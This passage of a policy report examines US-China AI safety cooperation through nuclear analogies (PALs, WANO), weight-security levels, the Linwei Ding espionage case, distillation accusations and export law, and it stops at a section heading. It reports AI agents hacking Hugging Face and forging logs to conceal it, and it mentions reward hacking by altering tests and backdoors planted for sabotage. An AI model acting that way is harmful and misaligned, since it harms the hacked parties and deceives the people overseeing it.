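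Hecker thinks ending the program with the weapons academy was a mistake. The United States lost a rare view of China's weapons complex, while the academy rebuilt itself as a modern scientific laboratory anyway and kept working with Russia. His criticism is hard to dismiss, although he helped create the program and so has a stake in its reputation.

His account also contains an argument against the exchanges. In his view, Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people, organized research and checked computer models against experiments. China's weapons academy later copied much of that system. Such knowledge stays useful longer than any single weapon design. Most of it probably came from American universities and open research laboratories, where Chinese scientists spent far more time than they did in exchanges on material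 security. But if safety work requires long stays at a leading laboratory, as Ding's argument implies, visitors may learn more about how it works than either side intended.

### What nuclear plant operators tell each other

Companies that run nuclear power plants have shared safety information across political divides for more than 35 years. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material over much of Europe, operators realized that one company's accident could damage all of them. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on May 15, 1989, according to WANO's *Our history*. The IAEA, the United Nations nuclear agency, says that every organization operating a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO, including those in the United States, Russia and China. WANO is not a regulator and has no direct ties to governments.

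WANO's page *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes two kinds of report through which members learn about each other's failures. One analyzes an event in depth so that other plants can avoid repeating it. The other, the SOER, covers the most serious events and trends and makes recommendations that every member is expected to follow. WANO also prepares training material so that the lessons reach plant staff as well as managers.

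Members also inspect each other. A team of experts from other plants visits a station, compares it with a description of an ideal plant and checks whether it has followed earlier recommendations. The first of these peer reviews took place in Hungary in 1992. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2014), reviewers examine areas including operations, maintenance, engineering, training, fire protection and emergency planning. A reviewer can judge all of these without learning how to design a competing reactor.

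WANO keeps its peer review results from the public, and only members can read them on its website. After each review, it also gives the plant a confidential numerical safety rating, intended to show the company's chief executive how the plant compares with the rest of the industry (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). The IAEA runs a similar review service but shares the results it has cleared for release with others in the industry on request (WANO, *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews*, 2025). Confidentiality makes it easier for a manager to admit a mistake, since the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a competitor's advertisement.

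The same secrecy makes it difficult to tell how well WANO works. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, argued that it "speaks volumes" that every commercial operator has joined voluntarily. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* reports that about half of the world's plants had hosted a review by early 2000. These figures show that operators find WANO worth joining, but they don't measure whether it prevents accidents.

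Safety records offer some evidence of whether sharing helped. James Ellis, who led the American body on which WANO modeled its reviews, credits that body with large improvements in the operation and safety of American plants, though he concedes that self-regulation is "not sufficient". Regulation changed and equipment improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much the reviews contributed. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation. Shared experience may have helped, but so may newer reactors and strict domestic rules. WANO did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima disaster, although it had existed for more than 20 years and the plant's owner was a member.

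### Which kinds of safety knowledge crossed the divide?

| Case | Complexity | Earlier contact between experts | Could safety be separated from the weapon or plant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PALs, Soviet Union | Low | Weak | Yes, as a general idea | United States described them openly |
| PALs, China | Higher by the 1980s | Growing | Less easily for newer types | Refused on treaty grounds |
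| PALs, Pakistan | High | Weak | Less easily for newer types | Refused; help with site security instead |
| Nuclear material, Russia | High | Strong, between equals | Yes | Worked for more than a decade |
| Nuclear material, China | High | Good, but politically fragile | Yes | Weapons laboratories stopped in 1999; civilian work continued |
| WANO | Moderate to high | Built up through reviews | Mostly | Lasting, with results kept private |

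Separability explains these results better than complexity does. Accounting for nuclear material is harder to teach than the idea of a coded switch, but American scientists taught it in both Russia and China because they could teach it without discussing warheads. Complexity affected how the two sides had to work, since they could share a simple idea in a speech, but complex systems took years of visits, which Congress or a foreign government could stop at any time. Neither factor explains the refusal of China's request in the early 1980s or the collapse in 1999, when law and domestic politics mattered more.

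AI developers may find it harder to separate safety from the product. Engineers could add an early PAL to a finished weapon, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same weights that give it its abilities. RAND points out that research into how models work internally, done mainly for safety, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers with few advanced chips, such as those in China. Much of AI safety may therefore be more like insensitive explosives than like PALs.

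The objection is convincing for safety methods that alter the model, but labs also protect models without altering them. Access controls on the computers holding the weights, alarms for unusual copying and records of every copy are much like the equipment in the vault near Beijing. Two labs could compare these measures without discussing how they train their models. They would have to leave out details that could help a thief, because some digital defenses work less well once an attacker knows about them. Chinese labs with open-weight models would need the advice mainly for models they haven't released.

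WANO's members could compare management, training and accidents for decades because these things revealed little about reactor design. RAND similarly recommends starting with AI topics such as risk management and incident reporting. But Chinese and American power plants don't compete for customers, while AI labs sell similar products to the same companies around the world. If a lab admits a failure to its peers, they could use it to win customers.

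## How do weights and training know-how leak, and what guards them?

An AI lab that refused all contact with Chinese researchers could still lose its secrets to hackers, its own staff, or customers who copy a model's answers. Safety collaboration adds to the danger only if it gives a rival something these routes don't, or makes one of them easier to use.

### The routes out of a lab

For its 2024 study of weight security, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack. Many require no knowledge of AI. An attacker might exploit a flaw in ordinary software, steal a password, enter a building or tamper with equipment before the lab buys it. Other attacks involve bribing or threatening an employee, or getting an accomplice hired. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real organizations. The experts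 disagreed about how feasible the most advanced attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

RAND's list also includes access that the organization approves, the category closest to safety collaboration. Two early leaks came from approved access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Both developers had given copies of their weights to people they trusted. A lab would avoid this risk by giving a safety partner only remote access to a model.

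Some attackers may now be AI agents. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide it by forging logs, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). RAND ranked attackers mainly by their money, skills and staff. If AI agents can do much of the work, a small group could soon mount an operation that RAND expected only from a large one.

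### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. It listed measures a lab would need at each level, in addition to those required at lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-step login, standard security products, access records |
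| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
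| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world; eight layers |

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters for any lab worried about its own staff, because SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. The step from SL3 to SL4 is more expensive. A lab at SL4 has to assume that its attackers know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so it can't rely on software alone for its most important protections. Research also becomes much slower and less convenient.

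RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some considered unnecessary or impractical. The levels therefore summarize informed opinion, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe.

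The experts did strongly support confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while a program is using it. In 2024, RAND considered it feasible soon but not yet ready for commercial use. RAND also concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, gives engineers a detailed standard for building SL5 data centers, but its publication doesn't mean that anyone has built one.

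### Where the labs stand

Labs say more about their security targets than about their results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections that it calls ASL-3. These include limits on how much data can leave the systems holding the weights, and a rule that a second person must approve certain access. Anthropic designed them mainly against sophisticated attackers without state backing. It did not promise to stop the most sophisticated insiders or state programs that single out the company. This target is close to RAND's SL3, but SL3 makes no exception for sophisticated insiders.

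Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations apply to models that reach a certain ability, so they don't show how secure Google's systems are today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for more dangerous models but doesn't rate it on RAND's scale.

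Outsiders can therefore only estimate a lab's security level. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker notes that no lab states its level publicly. The speaker also thinks that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A lab that did so would fall short of SL2, regardless of its other protections.

Training know-how is harder to guard, because a lab can't lock it in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scale to it and proposed five "insight security levels". The main defense is compartmentalization, where employees see only the parts of a project they need. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. At the top two, a lab might have to move research into isolated buildings, vet its staff intensively and restrict their travel and outside communication. A lab with such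 rules could hardly send its researchers to a joint workshop in Shanghai, but it could still send a written report that someone had checked first.

### Export controls on weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States had an export rule for model weights but never enforced it. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly concerned chips. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold only the largest training runs would cross. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exception for many destinations, but not for China. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because anyone could already download a stronger model.

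The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the framework. The Commerce Department argued that the framework would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. The withdrawal removed the only license requirement written specifically for weights.

General export law still covers unpublished weights, but not published ones. An American company needs a license to send unpublished weights to a firm on the Entity List, such as China's Zhipu, or abroad for certain military uses. The department can also act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That order went further than the 2025 rule because it restricted the use of a model as well as the transfer of its weights.

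An export rule can stop a company from willingly giving its weights to a foreign partner, but it does little to prevent theft. The withdrawal of the 2025 rule therefore matters more for joint projects than for espionage. Any lab that wanted to protect its weights from hackers would have had to pay for the same security with or without the rule.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved information about chips and data centers. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described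 Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together and the equipment that connects them.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied for a government talent program in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to 10.

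The case proves that an insider could remove valuable know-how from a leading AI company for about a year. It doesn't show that anyone stole a model's weights, or that a Chinese company built anything with the documents. The jury had to decide what Ding took and whom he meant to benefit, not how much it helped them. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, so one conviction is weak evidence of how often they happen.

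Ding worked at Google and used access that came with the job. A visiting safety researcher would have no reason to see chip designs, and a lab could refuse to show them without weakening the research. The case supports watching employees closely more than it supports avoiding safety collaboration.

### Accusations of distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires no break-in. American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of hiding their identities to do it on a large scale.

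Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

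Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but probably wouldn't use so many coordinated accounts. If Anthropic has described its records accurately, the evidence for organized copying is fairly strong, but outsiders can't inspect those records.

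DeepSeek may have gained more than its smaller number suggests. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers and to grade other answers, and both can be more useful than the answers themselves. Such feedback helped when Alibaba distilled its own Qwen3 models. A small model scored 55 percent on a difficult math contest after learning to copy a larger one's answers, and 74.4 percent after further training in which the larger model assessed its attempts at problems. This would probably work less well on a competitor's model, because Alibaba had full access to its own.

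The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to House lawmakers that February, according to the website Dear Hueman.

The White House took up the issue on April 23 in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China (Alper and Khanna, 2026, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*). He wrote that the government had information about tens of thousands of disguised accounts and would share it with American companies. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "baseless" and said that Beijing took intellectual property seriously. In the memo, the administration adopted the companies' accusation but added little public evidence.

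In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. The first point is true, but it doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts.

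By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the increase since June may reflect better detection.

All these figures count questions and answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two versions. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results.

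The accusations have already affected safety work. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups because distillers had exploited those programs most. Three American agencies have since advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A foreign safety tester who sends thousands of similar questions may look like a distiller, and altered answers would ruin the test without the tester knowing. So two labs that wanted to test each other's models would have to agree on accounts and limits beforehand.

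Chen reported that Washington wanted to raise distillation at talks with Beijing on AI safety in September. An adviser quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) expected the two governments to leave it for later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, and the administration also alleged that the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything learned from Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

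Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other AI experts called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output. China's government also rejected the accusation and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

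Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. Fable 5 was available before Anthropic suspended it in June, so Moonshot had more than 15 days to query it. A developer can also add another model's answers in the last phase of training, which takes far less time than the rest. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time even for that.

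On September 8, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supported the accusation, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The agencies also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, which they called the core of these companies' development strategy. They believed the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

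Part of the agencies' account conflicts with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek did release updated versions of V3 later that year, so the error may be in the dates rather than the list. The mistake is a reason not to accept the claim about K3 without seeing the data behind it. It doesn't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, though, and the agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish.

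Chinese developers have very likely used American models' answers in training, but it is much less certain that their progress depends on those answers. For K3, the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Why file size is a poor guide to risk

It is tempting to judge a leak by how much data it involves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A 50-page safety report is tiny by comparison:

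*1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte*

*50 pages × 500 words × 6 bytes = 150,000 bytes, or 0.15 megabytes*

The weights are nearly seven million times as large as the report's text, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. If hardware let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the weights, while the report could leave in less than two seconds. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. A lab might have to set the limit much higher, because 10 gigabytes is about 1.7 billion words and a popular model may write more than that for its customers every day.

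A limit on data leaving the servers offers little protection against distillation, because distillers don't need the weights, only the answers that the lab sells to its customers. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 1,000 words, they would total 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the trillion-parameter model.

Know-how can be smaller still. By the same arithmetic, the text of Ding's 2,000 pages would be about six megabytes. One useful training method fits in a single sentence: let the model practice on problems with checkable answers, and reward it when it gets them right. Developers now use this method widely to train models that reason step by step, and have published a great deal about it. A capable rival that heard the sentence a year before publication would still have had to work out the details, but it could have started its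 own experiments at once, knowing which method to try. The sentence would have been worth much more to that rival than gigabytes of server logs recording when each request arrived.

Before a lab clears a safety report for a foreign partner, however small the file, someone who understands training has to read it and decide whether any sentence in it would save a competitor months of work.

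## Which safety research can be shared without making the rival's models stronger?

Details that could save a rival months of work are much more common in some areas of safety research than in others. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas and asked how cooperation between rival countries could go wrong in each.

### Four risks in four areas

Joint work might improve AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities. It might also help one side more than the other, which mainly worries the country in the lead. Some projects could expose secrets outside AI. For example, researchers studying how AI might attack a country's computer networks would need to know those networks in detail. A dishonest partner could also use a project for sabotage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

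Bucknall and colleagues assessed these risks for verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and the software that researchers use to run experiments.

| Area | Improves AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
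|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Verification comes next because the two sides can agree beforehand what to check. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations are riskier because testers may need specialist knowledge of weapons and hacking, or elicitation techniques that also improve a model outside the test. Sharing computers is also risky because a partner could use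 them to train a dangerous model.

### How well does the ranking hold up?

The ratings are informed judgments that nobody has checked against real projects. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might rate the same risks differently. Verification also rates only half a step better than evaluations on three of the four risks, and no better on sabotage.

How much verification research reveals depends on the method. Two teams can work out the mathematics of a verification procedure without seeing each other's equipment. But they can't design a monitoring device for a particular chip without knowing the chip well, and an inspector who visits a data center will see how its owner protects it. Chinese nuclear scientists had a similar worry about revealing too much in the 1990s, when they declined to pool seismic records with the Americans.

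Protocols look safe partly because they contain little that is new. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks and left the benefits to later research, so a low risk rating doesn't mean that a topic is worth pursuing. Countries can also use standards for commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecoms standards that Chinese companies promoted through a United Nations agency and that China then applied to foreign firms, although they consider such misuse the exception.

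A lab can also reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it built them, a risk that the four categories don't really cover. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) discusses this problem in Track II dialogues, where experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments. If a lab mentions that it has started testing for a certain danger, listeners may conclude that its unreleased models are close to posing it. A sudden tightening of security could give the same impression. So a rival can learn something even from a conversation about procedures, although it may draw the wrong conclusion.

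The four areas are also broad. For example, testing whether models repeat common falsehoods and testing whether they can break into a power station are both evaluations, but running the second test jointly reveals much more. Labs need to judge each topic separately, starting with whether the work makes models more capable.

### How learning from human feedback made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a capability externality, in which safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognize. A person viewed about 900 pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate program learned to predict those choices, and training adjusted the figure's movements until the program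 rated them highly.

OpenAI applied the same idea to language models in InstructGPT, which it described in 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training that made InstructGPT more useful also made it invent facts less often and produce less toxic text when users asked it to be respectful.

Human feedback mostly trained the model to use its existing abilities to do what people asked. It added little new knowledge, and the model did slightly worse on some standard tests afterward. A rival would still value this training, because companies and armies want models that follow instructions.

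Other safety research has contributed to the design of models. Guest and Williams cite Hyena, a 2023 design for handling long texts that drew on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its developers matched a transformer's performance with 20 percent less training computation. If better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a 20 percent saving is equivalent to:

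*8 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.6 months of progress*

A saving like Hyena's would matter to a competitor only a few months behind. However, Hyena's developers measured it on small models, and the industry kept using transformers. Most interpretability research produces no comparable saving.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

To tell whether a method makes a model safer or just more capable, researchers have to measure the two separately. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, allow this. The researchers took dozens of chat models and combined each one's results on general tests into a single ability score. They weighted the tests to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. Then they compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark:

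*capabilities correlation = rank correlation between general ability and safety score*

A correlation of 1 means that a more capable model always gets a better safety score, and 0 means that capability and safety scores are unrelated. Many of the benchmarks had high correlations. For example, a quiz about popular misconceptions partly tests knowledge, so a model can do better by learning more facts without becoming more honest.

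A developer can present ordinary progress as safety progress by reporting results on such a test, and the paper calls this "safetywashing". A lab deciding what to share could also confuse the two. If its new "safety method" raises scores only on benchmarks that track ability, sharing it may give a competitor a general training improvement.

Sharing the benchmark itself is less of a problem. A high correlation between benchmark scores and model capability shows that capable models do well on the test, but it doesn't show that the questions would help anyone build a capable model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test might produce almost random scores.

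Later work has separated safety from ability more clearly. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Models were becoming more capable throughout that period. Some safety problems therefore persist as models improve. These are the best subjects for cooperation because their solutions are less likely to make a rival's models stronger.

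### Sorting the topics

Neither of the two papers on cooperation ranks the following topics directly, but their arguments support this order.

| Topic | Risk of strengthening a rival | What a lab could share | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk thresholds | Low | Terms, red lines and the reasons for them | Which thresholds its unreleased models are near |
| Weight-security standards | Low | General requirements and encryption methods | Its own defenses and their weaknesses |
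| Oversight methods | Low to moderate | Ways to detect and limit unusual behavior | Technical details of its own models |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Findings about models that anyone can download | Findings that suggest a more efficient design |
| Training methods for alignment | High | Published methods and general warnings | Unpublished recipes and training data |

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer promises to act, for instance by delaying a release. Experts from both countries have agreed on some "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. Seventeen Chinese firms signed similar promises in the first round of safety commitments organized by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and developers from several countries signed another set at the 2024 Seoul summit.

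Agreeing on which dangers to prioritize is harder. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of advanced AI but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control. Discussing such differences shows how each side thinks about risk but reveals almost nothing about how to train a model.

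Labs could also develop security standards together without describing their own security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encrypting model weights and on how outsiders could confirm that protections are adequate. They point out that countries already use common international standards for encryption while keeping their own systems private. Guest and Williams are more cautious, because details of a lab's defenses could help a thief. American intelligence agencies might also prefer Chinese labs to remain easy to spy on. But criminals can exploit poor security too, and if they stole a dangerous model, Americans could be among the victims.

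Oversight methods usually don't change a model's abilities. An anomaly detector, for example, warns when a model behaves unusually, and false alarms may make the model slower to use. Better oversight would still help a rival somewhat, because the rival could trust its models with more work. Guest and Williams also recommend work on what happens when AI systems interact. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. If American and Chinese agents trade or negotiate with each other, neither country can prevent such failures alone.

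Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter built to refuse requests for weapons instructions might also help a Chinese company block political questions. An American lab could share examples of dangerous chemistry requests more comfortably than a general system for classifying forbidden speech.

Two interpretability teams could limit the risk by studying an open-weight model that both can download. Neither would have to expose a private model, and each could check the other's results. They might still discover a way to make models more efficient, so they would need to decide in advance what to do with such a finding.

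Training methods for alignment are the hardest to share because they change how the model behaves. Reward hacking, for example, is a common problem in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, perhaps by altering the test meant to check its code. Preventing this makes the model more trustworthy, but probably also more capable, since it has to learn to do the task. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking. American developers have the same problem, so they could benefit from Chinese research.

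### What does sharing add to published research?

American and Chinese researchers already share a great deal through ordinary scientific collaboration. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers they wrote together had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was 2.5 times that of the next-highest pair, Britain and China. But the number grew by only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rate since 2010.

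In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. It still held that position in 2022, the last complete year in Bucknall and colleagues' data. These partnerships are a small part of the field, though, because American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the risks of frontier AI over the previous six months and identified 11 main research groups. Concordia's latest annual report found that monthly output rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). These counts don't show how good the papers are or whether any developer uses them.

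Published Chinese safety research covers some of the same subjects as Western research, and American labs can read it without a formal partnership. Recent Chinese papers cover whether AI agents can copy themselves and how to make protein-design models safer, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Another issue of the newsletter, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, lists work on interpretability and agent security, and describes a 90-page report from a Chinese standards body that identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards.

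Researchers from both countries also help summarize the evidence. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had contributions from a researcher at Concordia and others at American and British organizations. Such a report can help governments agree on the facts, but it can't include results that the labs haven't disclosed.

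A private exchange would therefore add the most where publication is slow or incomplete. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and a lab may notice a new kind of dangerous behavior in a model months before releasing it. Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions would be more productive if participants could describe such unpublished problems. But these details could also reveal how capable the unreleased model is. A lab could reduce that risk by reporting the problem and a simple way to check for it, while leaving out the model's size, training and scores.

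More information won't help if labs don't act on it. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to the Concordia figures that Thorbecke cites. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based partly on conversations around a July conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. These labs could already test their models more thoroughly using published methods.

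Some people Asia Society spoke to argued that American chip controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants the controls lifted, and the labs decide how much of their computing power to use for safety tests. Practical help with testing might help these labs more than another paper would, but it would require closer contact between engineers, which increases the risk of leaks.

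### What American law allows

American export rules mostly exempt published research. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company doesn't need a license to share technology that is available to the public without restrictions, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. The rules also exempt the results of "fundamental research", meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers normally publish and are free to publish. Both company and academic research can qualify.

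The exemption for fundamental research has two limits that matter for AI labs. Researchers lose it if they accept commercial or national security restrictions on publishing their results. It also doesn't cover controlled technology that a company supplies for the project and doesn't intend to publish. An American lab could therefore publish a joint study of model behavior with Chinese academics, but it couldn't use the study to send them controlled chip designs.

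Under US law, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export to China even if the conversation takes place in California. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to people with permanent residence or refugee status, so a Chinese engineer with a green card may be able to attend a meeting that a colleague on a work visa can't.

The company needs a license only if the technology requires one for China. Designs for advanced chips generally require one, but a method for noticing unusual model behavior generally doesn't. Sharing even fairly ordinary unpublished technology with Zhipu or others on the Entity List, however, requires a license. The Commerce Department's 2024 exception for standards work would cover some joint safety standards, but not general research collaboration.

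These rules favor publishing safety findings over exchanging them in private. If labs copied the confidentiality rules of WANO, the nuclear operators' association, and promised not to publish what they learned, they would lose the exemption for fundamental research. They could still exchange information that needs no license, but their lawyers would have to check each subject and each recipient.

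### What China allows to leave

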